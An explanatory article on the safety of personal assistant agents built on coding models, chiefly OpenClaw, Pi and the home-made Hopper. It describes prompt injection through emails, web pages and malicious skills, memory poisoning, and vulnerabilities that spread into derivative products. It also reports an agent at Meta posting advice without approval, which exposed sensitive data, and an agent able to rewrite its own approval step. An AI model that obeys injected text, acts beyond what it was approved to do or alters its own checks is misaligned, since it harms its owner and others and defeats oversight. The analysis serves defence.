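# Safety of Personal Assistant Agents Built on Coding Models

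## What is a personal assistant agent?

A personal assistant agent is software in which a language model carries out everyday tasks for one person by using that person's accounts, files and devices. That person, the owner, runs the agent and usually writes to it in an ordinary messaging app. The agent can answer email, change calendar entries, fill in web forms or buy things, whereas a plain chatbot can only reply with text.

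OpenClaw, the best-documented example, is a free and open-source assistant that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026 and changed installation, memory, skills and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

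An early OpenClaw user, the developer AJ Stuyvenberg, had the assistant handle emails with car dealers for several days and got $4,200 off the price of a car, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. Broad access makes such errands possible, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns owners that the assistant can run any command, read and write files, use network services and, once it has access to a messaging account, send messages to anyone.

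### The parts

A personal assistant agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what should come next. Raschka points out in *Components of A Coding Agent* that people often confuse the model with the product around it. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because a model on its own produces text but cannot act on anything.

The harness is the program around the model. It gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and carries out the actions the model requests. Each request is a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a calendar search for the word "dentist" over the next thirty days. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a strict division of labour in which the model emits tool calls and the harness handles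 them.

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read and edit files and run commands, made for programming. These tools are also useful well beyond programming. Anthropic argues that code is a general way to arrange actions, so "a strong coding model is also a strong general agent". It cites BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, where Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 45.3% to 61.6% once it could write code to filter the results of its tool calls. One benchmark, run by a company on its own model, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Developers have still acted on the idea. For example, Steinberger built OpenClaw around a small coding agent named Pi.

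Owners can extend an assistant with skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for doing a particular task, and people can share skills. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the model at first receives only a list of the available skills and their locations, and it requests a skill's full text when a task requires it.

Approvals and sandboxes limit what the agent can do. An approval is a rule that makes the harness hold an action until a person allows it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends limiting credentials too, so that code in the sandbox gets no passwords or keys unless someone explicitly grants them.

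Approvals and sandboxes are mechanisms outside the model. People confuse them with rules that the owner writes into the assistant's instructions, which are much weaker because other text the model reads can lead it to break them. freeCodeCamp's tutorial has the owner write in a file that the assistant must never submit a payment without confirmation, and it presents such lines as hard boundaries. OpenClaw's own developers more accurately describe the safety text in the prompt as advisory. For enforcement, they recommend approvals, sandboxing, restrictions on tools, and allowlists, which name the only permitted senders, commands or addresses.

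Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content that the model reads for a task, such as an email or a web page.

### Moving a dentist appointment

Suppose the owner texts "move my dentist appointment to next week and tell my partner". OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the steps the software follows for any such message, from intake to the model, then the tools, and finally storage.

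The message first reaches the gateway, the always-running process that links messaging apps, the model and the tools. The gateway converts the WhatsApp or Telegram message into a standard form and checks who sent it. On most messaging channels, the gateway by default sends a stranger a pairing code and does not pass the message on, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. At this point the only new text comes from the owner, or from whoever is holding the owner's phone. The gateway is already connected to the owner's messaging accounts, but the model has not received anything yet.

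Next the harness assembles what the model will read. It has to do this every time because the model keeps no record of earlier turns. The harness includes general instructions from OpenClaw's developers, descriptions of the tools, the list of skills, the conversation so far, and several plain text files. These files cover how the assistant should behave, who the owner is, and what the assistant has noted for the long term. By default, OpenClaw includes at most 12,000 characters from any one of these files and 60,000 from all of them together. If the assistant has the partner's name and number, they probably come from these files.

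This bundle has more authors than it appears to. The developers wrote one part and the owner wrote another. The assistant wrote some of the memory notes on earlier days, perhaps after reading somebody's email, and strangers wrote the descriptions of any skills the owner downloaded.

The harness now sends the bundle to the model, which often runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenClaw's standing instructions give the time zone but not the current time, so the model may need a tool call to get today's date before it can work out what "next week" means. It then requests a calendar search for the appointment and a mailbox search for the clinic's last message. The harness checks that each request has the right form and runs it, so a well-formed request for the wrong appointment passes the check. If the owner has connected a whole mailbox, the assistant can search bank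 letters and password resets as well as the clinic's reminders.

The tools return text. The calendar search returns an entry that the owner typed or the clinic's booking system created. The mailbox search returns the clinic's confirmation, with an address for changes, and possibly also a newsletter and a stranger's message containing the word "dentist". The harness adds all of it to what the model reads on the next round, so the model reads outsiders' words alongside the owner's. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes how OpenClaw puts markers around outside content to label it as untrusted, but the label is also text and works only if the model heeds it.

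The model then requests to send an email asking the clinic for Thursday of next week and a message to the partner. It has written both from everything above, and they go out from the owner's accounts. Whether anyone reviews them first depends on the settings. OpenClaw's default for a single trusted owner allows host execution, meaning commands that run directly on the owner's machine, without asking, and its developers call this an intentional choice about the user's experience. By default, an assistant with the messaging tool can also write to conversations and messaging services other than the one the request came from. Unless the owner has set restrictions, the assistant therefore has permission to message far more people than the one the owner's instruction was about.

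Requests and results alternate in this way until the model produces an ordinary reply, such as one saying that it has written to the clinic and told the partner. The harness stores the conversation, and the assistant may add a line about the new date to its memory file. A sentence from a stranger's email can also end up in the assistant's memory and still be there a month later. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that errors, injected text and private details can persist in storage and affect what the assistant does later, in other channels or for other users.

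### Why a wrong action costs more than a wrong answer

A chatbot that gets a date wrong can do real damage, but only after a person reads the date, believes it and acts on it. In the dentist example, the agent acts on the wrong date without a person reading it first. The clinic gives the old slot to another patient and the partner rearranges an afternoon, and both changes remain in place when the owner notices the mistake. Jin and colleagues attribute this difference to tools, through which an error in reasoning or an injected instruction becomes a real action on files, services or devices.

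How much harm a failure can cause depends heavily on what the harness lets the model do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three features of an AI system's environment that affect how severe a failure can be: the importance of the systems it interacts with, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it is authorised to take. The report is discussing people losing control of AI systems, which is far more serious than a mishandled appointment, but the same reasoning applies to personal assistants. For example, an assistant that can only read a calendar cannot move an appointment, even if it misreads the calendar badly.

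Anthropic suggests that the harness hold actions that are hard to reverse until the user confirms them. This is difficult for assistants built on coding agents. Their most powerful tool is the command line, which makes them versatile but also makes their actions hard to sort by risk, because the harness receives a single line of text in the same format whether the command lists a folder or deletes it. A tool made only for sending messages would give the harness a recipient and the message text, which it could check or show to the user.

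### Five sources of harm

Suppose the appointment is gone and the partner has received a message that should never have been sent. These failures could have quite different causes, and a defence against one cause may do nothing against another.

The model may have made a mistake, such as moving the wrong one of two dentist appointments in the calendar, one of which was a child's, or telling the partner that Thursday was settled before the clinic had answered. In that case, nobody attacked anything and every program worked as its developers intended. If the agent had asked for approval, the owner might have caught the error by reading the request before tapping "yes".

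A software flaw is a fault in the gateway, the harness or a tool, such as an access check that lets a stranger in. A more capable model helps little, because the fault is in the code around it. OpenClaw's developers define this category narrowly. If a reported prompt injection misleads the model but doesn't bypass a login, policy or sandbox, they close the report without action. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, because developers can fix a broken login check but can't fix a model's susceptibility to prompt injection in the same way. However, the owner loses the same data in either case.

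A malicious add-on reaches the assistant because the owner installs it. For example, the owner might install a skill for booking appointments from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection, that includes a script its writer added to copy the address book. The harness presents a skill to the model as guidance to follow, so the attacker doesn't have to hide instructions in other material. Checking who may text the assistant doesn't stop this attack, and neither does reading incoming mail carefully.

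Hostile content can reach an assistant without anyone installing anything. The email from an unknown sender that mentioned "dentist" was bait, and one of its sentences contained instructions for the assistant. The sender didn't need permission to message the assistant directly. OpenClaw's developers warn that web pages, emails, documents and pasted logs can carry such instructions even when only the owner can message the assistant. Jin and colleagues sort attackers' goals into redirecting the task, extracting data and causing destruction. An assistant that is halfway through an errand with the mailbox open is exposed to all three.

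Hostile text can also come from someone who messages the assistant directly. OpenClaw's developers describe most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". A trust boundary is a line across which a system must check requests because the two sides have different rights. OpenClaw's design assumes one trust boundary per gateway, so everyone who can message an assistant with tools is on the same side and shares the assistant's powers. If the owner's partner can also text the assistant, the partner can probably have it read the owner's mail.

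Finally, the owner may have intended the message. An owner can use an assistant to harass a partner, deceive the clinic or pester more strangers than they could easily contact by hand. The protections described so far mostly don't help here, because the allowlist admits the owner and the approval request goes to the person who wants the harm done. The main safeguard left inside the assistant is the model's training to refuse, which appears to weaken in this setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), citing studies that go back to 2024, reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are when they run as chatbots. A model's record of refusals in conversation is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with access to an owner's accounts.

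## How do developers turn a coding agent into an assistant?

Peter Steinberger was using Claude Code, a coding agent, for general errands months before OpenClaw existed. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and it runs in a terminal, the window where people type commands. Steinberger told it to set up a new Mac from a backup disk, and it restored the settings and programs in under an hour. It also converted about 40 blog posts to a new format, removed the recent apps from the Mac's Dock, and drafted new posts after reading his old ones for style.

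Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command. Steinberger turned these prompts off on an ordinary Mac, using an option that Anthropic intended only for isolated environments with no internet connection. Steinberger kept hourly backups and a full copy of the disk in case of damage. Steinberger reported that working without prompts saved an hour a day and that nothing broke in two months.

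That is a short record from one expert who could read the commands. The backups also covered only one kind of damage. They can restore a deleted folder, but they can't undo a mistaken email or a leaked password, and both are much more likely once the agent has access to a mailbox.

### Pi, the coding agent inside OpenClaw

Steinberger's enthusiasm spread to two friends, the programmers Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher. In May 2025 the three built a first project together in Steinberger's flat in Vienna, as Zechner recalls in *I've sold out* (2026). Zechner later wrote a new coding agent, Pi, and Steinberger built OpenClaw (previously called Warelay, Clawdbot and Moltbot) on top of it.

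Zechner wrote Pi out of frustration with Claude Code, which had filled up with unwanted features and whose instructions and tools changed with every release. Pi is small by design. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) lists its four tools: "read" opens a file, "write" creates or overwrites one, "edit" replaces an exact passage with another, and "bash" runs a command. The standing instructions and tool descriptions total fewer than 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), or roughly 750 words.

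Zechner argues that so little is enough because AI companies have already trained their leading models heavily on this kind of work. As evidence, Zechner ran Pi on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and pointed to the ranking of an even barer agent, Terminus 2. That agent only passes text to and from a terminal, yet it was keeping up with far more elaborate competitors. The benchmark tests technical work, so these results don't show how well a small toolset handles somebody's email.

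Pi runs every command without asking for approval and with all the permissions of the user who started it. Zechner regards the checks in other coding agents as "mostly security theater". He argues that an agent that can read private files, run code and reach the network has too many ways to send data out for any filter to block them all, and that an agent without network access is mostly useless. Users uncomfortable with the lack of checks can run Pi in a container, a type of sandbox.

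This is a strong argument against relying on permission prompts to stop data theft, but a weaker one against using prompts at all, because they can also catch honest mistakes, such as an email addressed to the wrong clinic. Zechner was writing for programmers, who can usually fix honest mistakes in a few minutes.

### Why a shell and a file editor are enough

A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, and bash is a widely used one. An agent can use it to start almost any program on the machine, move files, change settings and fetch web pages. It can also use curl, a standard command, to send requests to the many online services that accept them from other programs. If no existing command does what a task needs, the model can write a short program with one tool and run it with another.

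The model often lacks knowledge of the particular programs on its owner's machine. *Turning a Coding Agent into a Personal Assistant*, by a former OpenClaw user, explains how to give Pi that knowledge. To let Pi send text messages, the user installed BlueBubbles, which gives other software access to Apple's iMessage, and wrote a skill listing the web addresses for reading chats and sending messages. Pi reads the skill and sends the message with curl, so nobody had to add a messaging feature to Pi.

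Zechner prefers this approach to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. With MCP, the harness typically loads the description of every tool at the start of a session. Zechner counted 13,700 tokens of descriptions for one popular browser-control package and 18,000 for another, or 7–9% of the text the model could take in at once. A short manual takes up almost no space until the agent needs it and opens it.

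Programs that offer only buttons and menus are harder for a coding agent to use. The former OpenClaw user has a skill for those too, built on a tool that takes screenshots, clicks and types.

The list of tools is therefore a poor guide to what such an agent can do. If an owner removes a "send message" tool but the agent still has the shell and the password, it can still send messages.

Pi can also write its own extensions, which are programs that add tools or change how it works. The agent writes the code, reloads it, tests it and repeats until the extension works. In *Pi*, Ronacher (2026) describes a to-do manager and a code reviewer that the agent built this way from specifications alone. Another of Ronacher's extensions intercepts commands for one software installer and redirects them to another.

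An extension like that could presumably also hold risky commands for approval. But Pi has unrestricted access to files, so it can edit the extension itself. The restriction would therefore catch the agent's mistakes but offer little protection if an attacker had used injected text to hijack its task.

Ronacher uses many skills but has the agent write them instead of downloading them. This avoids skills written by strangers, but it means the owner is the only person who might check the code.

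### What OpenClaw adds

A coding agent stays idle in a terminal until someone types something. OpenClaw's main additions let people reach the agent from outside the terminal, let it start work unprompted, and expand what it can use.

A gateway lets the owner reach the agent through chat apps. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each machine has a single gateway, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat. The owner can text from a train and have a command run on the computer at home. Jin and colleagues see a drawback, since one program controls access from every channel and assigns each incoming message to a conversation.

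Phones and other computers can connect to the gateway as extra devices and give the assistant access to a camera, a screen recording or the current location. A paired phone can therefore let the assistant observe the owner's surroundings as well as access their files. The owner must approve each new device, although the gateway can automatically approve a connection from its own machine.

The assistant's memory includes text files about the owner and about lasting facts, as well as a dated file of notes for each day, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. A background process called dreaming, on by default, regularly picks material from the daily notes to keep for the long term. To guard against planted memories, it leaves out material that OpenClaw has recorded as coming from untrusted sources. Owners can also import the memories of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A note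 in memory telling the assistant to ask before acting is only advisory, like the safety text in the prompt.

Scheduled runs are perhaps the biggest departure from ordinary coding work, because the agent acts without being prompted, possibly while nobody is watching. OpenClaw used to wake the model every 30 minutes by default to check for anything that needed attention. The current version replaces this "heartbeat" with ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own timetable and instructions, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Coding agents are gaining the same ability. A session of Anthropic's Claude Code can now hold up to 50 scheduled tasks, including one-off reminders.

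Browser control lets the assistant use websites that have no API. The assistant can work in a browser where the owner is already logged in, so it may not need a password to act as the owner. Jin and colleagues list hijacking these sessions among the main attacks on OpenClaw.

Skills came with Pi, and OpenClaw added the public collection, ClawHub.

### Is Pi still the core?

Current versions of OpenClaw no longer use Pi to run the agent. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime architecture* states that OpenClaw's own code now does this and that no outside agent framework remains. The only remaining component from the Pi project is a toolkit for drawing the terminal interface, though the settings still accept "pi" as an old name for the built-in harness. OpenClaw's developers were still calling their default harness "PI" in May 2026, so they probably absorbed much of Pi instead of starting again. Pi continues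 as a separate open-source project at Earendil, the company Zechner joined in April 2026.

Many owners now use Codex as the harness that runs commands. OpenClaw made it the default for OpenAI's models in May 2026. Codex manages the exchange between the model and tools, and has its own tools for editing files and running commands. OpenClaw still handles the messaging channels, memory, scheduled jobs, browser and gateway. Owners can also choose harnesses from GitHub Copilot, Meta's Muse Code or Anthropic's command-line program.

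Other developers also divide the work this way. Nous Research's *Codex App-Server Runtime* describes an optional setting that makes Hermes, a comparable assistant, "the shell around" Codex. OpenAI encourages developers to build on the Codex harness instead of writing their own. OpenAI reports that two harness features, keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3%.

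The change of harness also affects safety. Two people with the same version of OpenClaw may have different programs running their commands because they chose different models. OpenClaw's *Agent runtimes* explains that add-ons can inspect and modify tool calls when OpenClaw runs the tools itself. When Codex runs a command with its own tools, those add-ons depend on the access points Codex provides. An owner who switches models may therefore weaken a safeguard without changing any security setting. A security test of OpenClaw is also hard to interpret unless the testers say which harness they used.

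### Two home-made assistants

The former OpenClaw user rebuilt the assistant on Pi in about two days. Pi did most of the programming, while the user described what they wanted and tested the results. The assistant has 12 skills of roughly 50 to 100 lines each, including ones for iMessage, Gmail, the calendar, a task list and the household budget. A Telegram bot lets the user message it from a phone.

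Pi has no scheduler, so this user turned the three most valuable OpenClaw routines into small scripts that the Mac runs on a schedule. Every 15 minutes, one script collects new text messages, has a Claude model pick out anything that needs doing, and adds it to the task list. The second summarises unread email every hour. At 5 am, the third prepares a page of notes with the day's calendar.

The user chose separate scripts because they are easier to debug than a framework, but they also have a safety benefit. The message and email scripts call the model directly instead of starting Pi, so the model that reads strangers' messages can only return text. A hostile message might put a false item on the task list, but it couldn't get that model to run a command. The separation is incomplete because the scripts also write to notes that Pi can read later with all its tools available.

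Memory is less carefully separated. The user imported about 370 facts and 200 lessons from OpenClaw, and says the assistant remembers the login details for a budgeting service. Anyone who can trick the model into revealing its memory might also get the login details.

This user reports mundane failures. The message script twice stopped working without warning when BlueBubbles went down. The email script began to duplicate entries, and the user found the bug in two minutes. Someone who hadn't chosen and tested every part might not have known where to look.

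Hopper, a home assistant built on Claude Code, has far more freedom. According to @_chrisbarnhart in *My Personal Agent Harness Powered by Claude Code*, it runs around the clock on a Mac mini and does about thirty household jobs, from controlling the lights to logging meals. Its owner talks to it through a watch, a phone or a browser. When Hopper lacks an ability, it edits the source code of the server it runs on, restarts the server and uses the new function.

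Hopper also does scheduled work, such as collecting statistics every Friday at four on the opposing teams in a child's basketball games. The owner asks for the job, Hopper drafts it, and the owner approves the draft. On Friday the server starts a new Claude session, which carries out the job unsupervised, with permission to write files and run any command. The owner has approved the plan, but not the specific commands the session runs or the web content it reads.

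Hopper wrote or helped write the scheduling system that contains this approval step, and it can also rewrite that system, so the approval step is only as dependable as the agent it is supposed to control. The owner presents self-modification as the main attraction, and it explains how one person could cover thirty jobs with a few hundred lines of connecting code. Neither home-made assistant comes with a systematic test, so both show what people can build but are weaker evidence of how safely it runs.

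Professional developers have also had trouble. Before Zechner joined Earendil, Ronacher and a colleague there each built a version of an email agent named Elwing. The colleague's version misbehaved during a long conversation in which testers were trying to make it do so. Zechner writes that the company has since retired it.

### From a code base to an inbox

Programmers have some good reasons to be relaxed about coding agents. Most keep their code in a version-control system, which records each change and can reverse it. Automated tests show whether the program still works. The agent mostly reads code that the programmer or trusted colleagues wrote. If it asks to run a command, the programmer can usually tell what the command would do.

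Programmers can also reject bad work before it has any effect. Zechner closes or revises many proposed changes to Pi because the agents that wrote them missed something important, and concludes that "we trust our agents too much". A proposal changes Pi only if someone accepts it, so rejecting a bad one takes some of Zechner's time but prevents any harm to Pi.

An email takes effect when it arrives. The closest equivalent to Zechner's queue is the drafts folder, which works as a safeguard only if the assistant's login doesn't let it send email. An assistant that only writes drafts would still save its owner a lot of work. Purchases and cancelled bookings may have no equivalent. Jin and colleagues include irreversible actions without confirmation in their list of attacks on OpenClaw. There is also no automated test for whether a reply to a landlord disclosed too much.

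The inbox also exposes the agent to text from strangers, as in the dentist example. Jin and colleagues describe a use in which the owner asks OpenClaw to summarise recent conversations and make a to-do list. OpenClaw may then carry out some of the items, for example by scheduling meetings or sending follow-up messages. The people who wrote to the owner therefore influence what goes on the list. Coding agents face a milder version of this problem. Zechner acknowledges that files and command output can contain hostile instructions, and programmers routinely use packages by people they have never met. But programmers can choose which packages to use, whereas anyone with the address can write to an inbox.

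The contrast has exceptions. An owner can move a calendar entry back in seconds, and a coding agent with the wrong password can destroy a company's database. Reading permission requests didn't necessarily keep programmers safe, either. Steinberger switched the requests off, and Zechner left them out of Pi because, he said, "everybody" was working without them anyway. These programmers' main protection was their backups, version control and ability to notice that something had gone wrong.

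A household that installs an assistant with the same permissive settings may have none of these. Turning the permission prompts back on would help less than it seems, because an owner who can't read a shell command has little basis for refusing it.

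## How do these assistants reach the public, and who runs them?

At first, users had to download OpenClaw's source code and set it up themselves. Companies have since packaged, hosted and rewritten it, and have built rivals that need almost no setup. These assistants look much alike to the person texting a request, but they differ in who decides when the software changes, who holds the credentials for the owner's accounts and who can read the record of the assistant's actions.

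### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

Steinberger published the program as Warelay in November 2025 and was calling it Clawdbot by early January. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026. He didn't like that name and changed it to OpenClaw three days later. Some security warnings from that January use the older names.

Interest in the project grew very fast. By mid-February it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The star count was 247,000 on 2 March, and the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) put it at 370,000 in May. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add in one click, so these numbers measure attention better than use.

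People outside the project cannot easily tell how many people use OpenClaw. OpenClaw says that, by default, an installation contacts the project only to check for new versions. In mid-2026, the project announced that 4.5 million "new claws" were appearing every week, but it did not define a claw. That rate would give about 234 million a year, so the figure is very unlikely to be a count of new owners. It may include repeated or automated installations.

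Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and would move OpenClaw to a foundation. He said he had always wanted the project to stay open source, and that OpenAI had made strong commitments to let him keep working on it. The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, was operating by early July. It has paid staff and works with more than 30 organisations, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tencent.

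The foundation describes itself as neutral ground for every AI company. That claim has some support, since the licence lets anyone copy and change the code, and the University of Michigan is a larger donor than OpenAI. But OpenAI is still a major donor, and it employs Steinberger, who has a team there working on shared product improvements. According to OpenClaw's announcement, he "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". An assistant's owner is therefore relying partly on OpenAI's promise to leave the project independent, though the licence would let other developers continue with a copy if OpenAI broke that promise.

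Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. According to OpenClaw, it contained more than 16,000 accepted changes from 933 contributors, about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. Results from security tests of earlier versions may therefore not hold for this one. By then OpenClaw had many competitors. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* argues that the functions that made it famous were now everywhere.

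### Who controls updates, keys and logs

In the table below, "keys" are the passwords, codes and saved logins that let an assistant into other services, and "logs" are the stored conversations and records of actions. The entries describe the usual arrangement, but individual products can differ.

| How people get the assistant | Who decides on updates | Where the keys are | Who can read the logs |
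|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw on the owner's computer | The owner | The owner's computer | The owner |
| OpenClaw on a rented server | The owner | The hosting company's computer | The owner and, technically, the host |
| One-click hosting | Usually the host | The host's computer | The owner and the host |
| A packaged derivative | Its maker, then the owner | Usually the owner's computer | The owner and sometimes the maker |
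| Microsoft Scout | Microsoft, within the employer's policies | Microsoft's identity system | The employer and probably Microsoft |
| Dots or Muse | OpenAI or Meta | The company's servers | The user and the company |

In every row, the company that runs the language model receives the text the model reads, unless the model runs on the owner's hardware.

**Self-installation** gives the owner the most control and the most work. According to OpenClaw's *Platforms overview*, Windows users in May 2026 had to set up a Linux environment, then type commands to fetch the code, build it and register a process that runs all the time. In January, one of the project's maintainers had warned that people who couldn't use a command line shouldn't run OpenClaw.

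Installation has since become easier. The project now offers a Mac installer, and in version 2.0 people finish the setup by chatting with the assistant. The old process kept out many of the people least able to notice a bad command. They can now install the assistant, but sandboxing and approvals are still off by default.

OpenClaw's developers sign each release so the owner's computer can check that the files came from the foundation, but a signature can't show that the code is free of flaws. Owners also have to keep up with frequent releases. Before version 2.0, the project put out 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. The foundation has since added a slower release channel for people who value stability.

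**Rented servers** keep the assistant running while the owner's laptop is closed and keep it away from the laptop's files, although it can still reach any account the owner connects. The owner has to install security fixes for both the server and OpenClaw. A one-click hosting service does this work, but the owner then depends on it to install fixes promptly and protect its customers' keys. A break-in at the service could expose many households at once.

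The foundation runs no hosting service, so hosting is left to others. In February 2026 the owner of ai.com, a web address bought for $70 million, advertised a version of OpenClaw as secure and usable without technical skill. Willison called it vaporware at the time because visitors could only reserve a username.

**Derivatives** are products based on OpenClaw's code or design. NVIDIA's NemoClaw uses one command to install OpenClaw, NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*, businesses can read and change every layer. NanoClaw is a much smaller program that runs the agent in containers. In *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put NanoClaw's core at about 4,000 lines of code and liked that it was small enough to hold in one's head. Outsiders can check a program of that size much more easily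 than one that took in 16,000 changes in a single release.

**Chinese companies** were especially quick to adopt OpenClaw. Tencent released a suite of OpenClaw products, and Alibaba Cloud, Moonshot and Xiaomi released apps that support it, according to The AI Economy's *How OpenClaw Could Transform Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Z.ai, which makes its own language models, also announced a service. Other developers adapted OpenClaw to Chinese messaging apps and to DeepSeek's models. An owner who uses one of these versions may be trusting different companies with the model, messages and updates than an owner in Europe would. The Chinese government has restricted the use of OpenClaw in state bodies and banks.

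Tencent contributes to OpenClaw by paying full-time maintainers who work on security and on ClawHub. Its security team can also report vulnerabilities directly to the project.

**Microsoft Scout** is an assistant for employees. It grew out of Lobster, an OpenClaw assistant that Microsoft employee Omar Shahine built in his spare time, according to Microsoft's interview with him. Microsoft (2026) announced Scout in June as an experimental release for selected customers. Scout works with an employee's chats, email, calendar and files, and can schedule meetings or block out time without being asked.

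Each Scout agent has its own identity in the employer's directory, so the employer can trace an action to a particular agent. The agent can reach only approved resources, and the employer's rules against leaking data apply before it sends or writes anything. Sensitive actions "can require" a person's approval, but someone has to choose that setting. The role of owner is split between the employee, whom Scout works for, and the employer, who sets many of its limits.

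Other companies have used OpenClaw's reputation to sell closed products. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, pitched its agents in March as a more secure alternative. The same article gives a reason for caution about such claims. Meta is a large company with its own security staff, but an agent it ran in-house posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and staff gained access to sensitive data as a result.

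### How flaws pass into derived products

A fix to OpenClaw protects a derivative's users only once the derivative includes it. The best evidence on this comes from the Chinese security company 360, which used its own bug-hunting AI agent to examine OpenClaw and ten derivatives. In May 2026, 360 reported 23 confirmed vulnerabilities, four in OpenClaw and 19 in the derivatives, each of which had at least one.

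Of the 23 flaws, 360 rated two critical, ten high and eleven medium. Both critical flaws were in a product called CoPaw and let an attacker run commands remotely. 360 reported all the flaws to the developers and to Chinese vulnerability databases.

Bundling is the most direct way for a flaw to spread. Some makers include a finished copy of OpenClaw in their installer, and users keep that copy until the maker releases a new one. 360 found that the latest version of one business product still contained an old copy of OpenClaw with a known flaw in its login check, which could let an outsider take control. Makers who have customised OpenClaw heavily may take even longer to update, because a new version can break their changes. They may have many fixes to catch up on, since OpenClaw had published more than 535 security advisories by 11 May.

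Makers of OpenClaw derivatives also add flaws of their own. 360 examined five typical derivatives and found that they generally kept OpenClaw as the core and added features around it. In one product, the added browser control had no login check, so a malicious web page could control the assistant's browser and take over the user's account. In another, the added email skill let a malicious attachment overwrite important files. OpenClaw's advisories did not cover either flaw.

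Some assistants written from scratch also had security flaws. One had gaps in the check meant to keep it from reaching private network addresses, a kind of mistake OpenClaw had also made. Another mishandled the names of files that arrived through Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging app, so a sender could place files outside the assistant's working folder. Like OpenClaw, both had the difficult job of accepting material from many sources on a machine where they had broad powers.

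Even added protections were incomplete. One product scanned skills for malicious code before using them, but its tool for restoring saved data could replace part of an approved skill without another scan.

These cases show that flaws can spread in each of these ways, but not how often. 360 kept the products in its case studies anonymous and didn't say how many of the 23 flaws were inherited, added or repeated. The counts are also a poor way to rank the products by safety. Nanobot had seven flaws and several others had one, but the difference might reflect how closely the agent examined each product. 360 also had a reason to stress how much its tool had found, because it was demonstrating that tool.

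360 concludes that ordinary patches can't fix such deep problems, but its examples only partly support this. A faster update would have closed the hole in the bundled copy, and a login check would have protected the browser control. The repeated mistakes in rewritten products are better evidence, because they suggest that developers will keep making them as long as assistants combine so many inputs with so much power.

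### Paying for the model

OpenClaw is free, but someone has to pay for the model it uses. Version 2.0 looks for model access the owner already has, such as an API key, a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, or a model on the owner's computer.

An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a company's model. The company bills the key's owner according to how much text the model reads and writes, so an assistant that runs scheduled jobs all night keeps adding to the bill. Anyone who steals the key may be able to run up charges on the owner's account.

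A subscription is attractive for an always-on assistant because its monthly price is fixed. But a model company may sell the subscription for use only in its own apps. This is one reason it matters that OpenClaw can use Codex or the owner's copy of Claude Code as its harness.

OpenAI appears to welcome this kind of connection, since it encourages developers to build on Codex and supports OpenClaw directly. That doesn't mean every consumer plan covers every outside assistant.

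Anthropic's position is harder to infer from what developers have built. In *Behalf.bot Is Now Open Source*, scrollinondubs advertises a home-made assistant based on Claude Code that can "legally run" on a Claude Max subscription, but this is the developer's interpretation, not a ruling from Anthropic. OpenClaw's ability to use a Claude login doesn't settle the matter either, because what a subscriber may do depends on Anthropic's terms. An owner who builds daily routines around an assistant that runs on a subscription could lose it if Anthropic changed those terms or how it enforces them.

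Cost is a likely reason for model companies to care. A person chatting stops to read and think, but an agent can send requests around the clock for the same monthly fee. OpenAI had this problem with its own assistant, Dots. It first offered Dots only on a $100-a-month plan, and OpenAI executive Adam Fry called the features "compute-heavy" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI brought Dots to the $20 plan in December, after making its models more efficient.

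The developer of Behalf.bot also sells installation for €250. This may help people who couldn't set it up themselves, but they have to trust the installer with a system that will have access to their accounts.

Paid access can also change who keeps the logs. Hermes, an assistant from Nous Research, sends no usage data when people host it themselves. Through its paid subscription, Nous Portal, Nous collects prompts, uploaded files and outputs, and may use them to make datasets and models unless the customer turns on a privacy mode. This description comes from OpenClaw, a direct competitor, which cites Nous's privacy policy.

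With a local model, the owner pays no monthly fee and doesn't depend on an outside company to run the model. But the owner has to supply a powerful enough computer, and the models that fit on one at home are generally less capable than the best commercial ones. Running the model locally also doesn't stop the assistant from sending data out through its tools, so it can still email a private document to the wrong person.

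### Dots, Muse and Cowork

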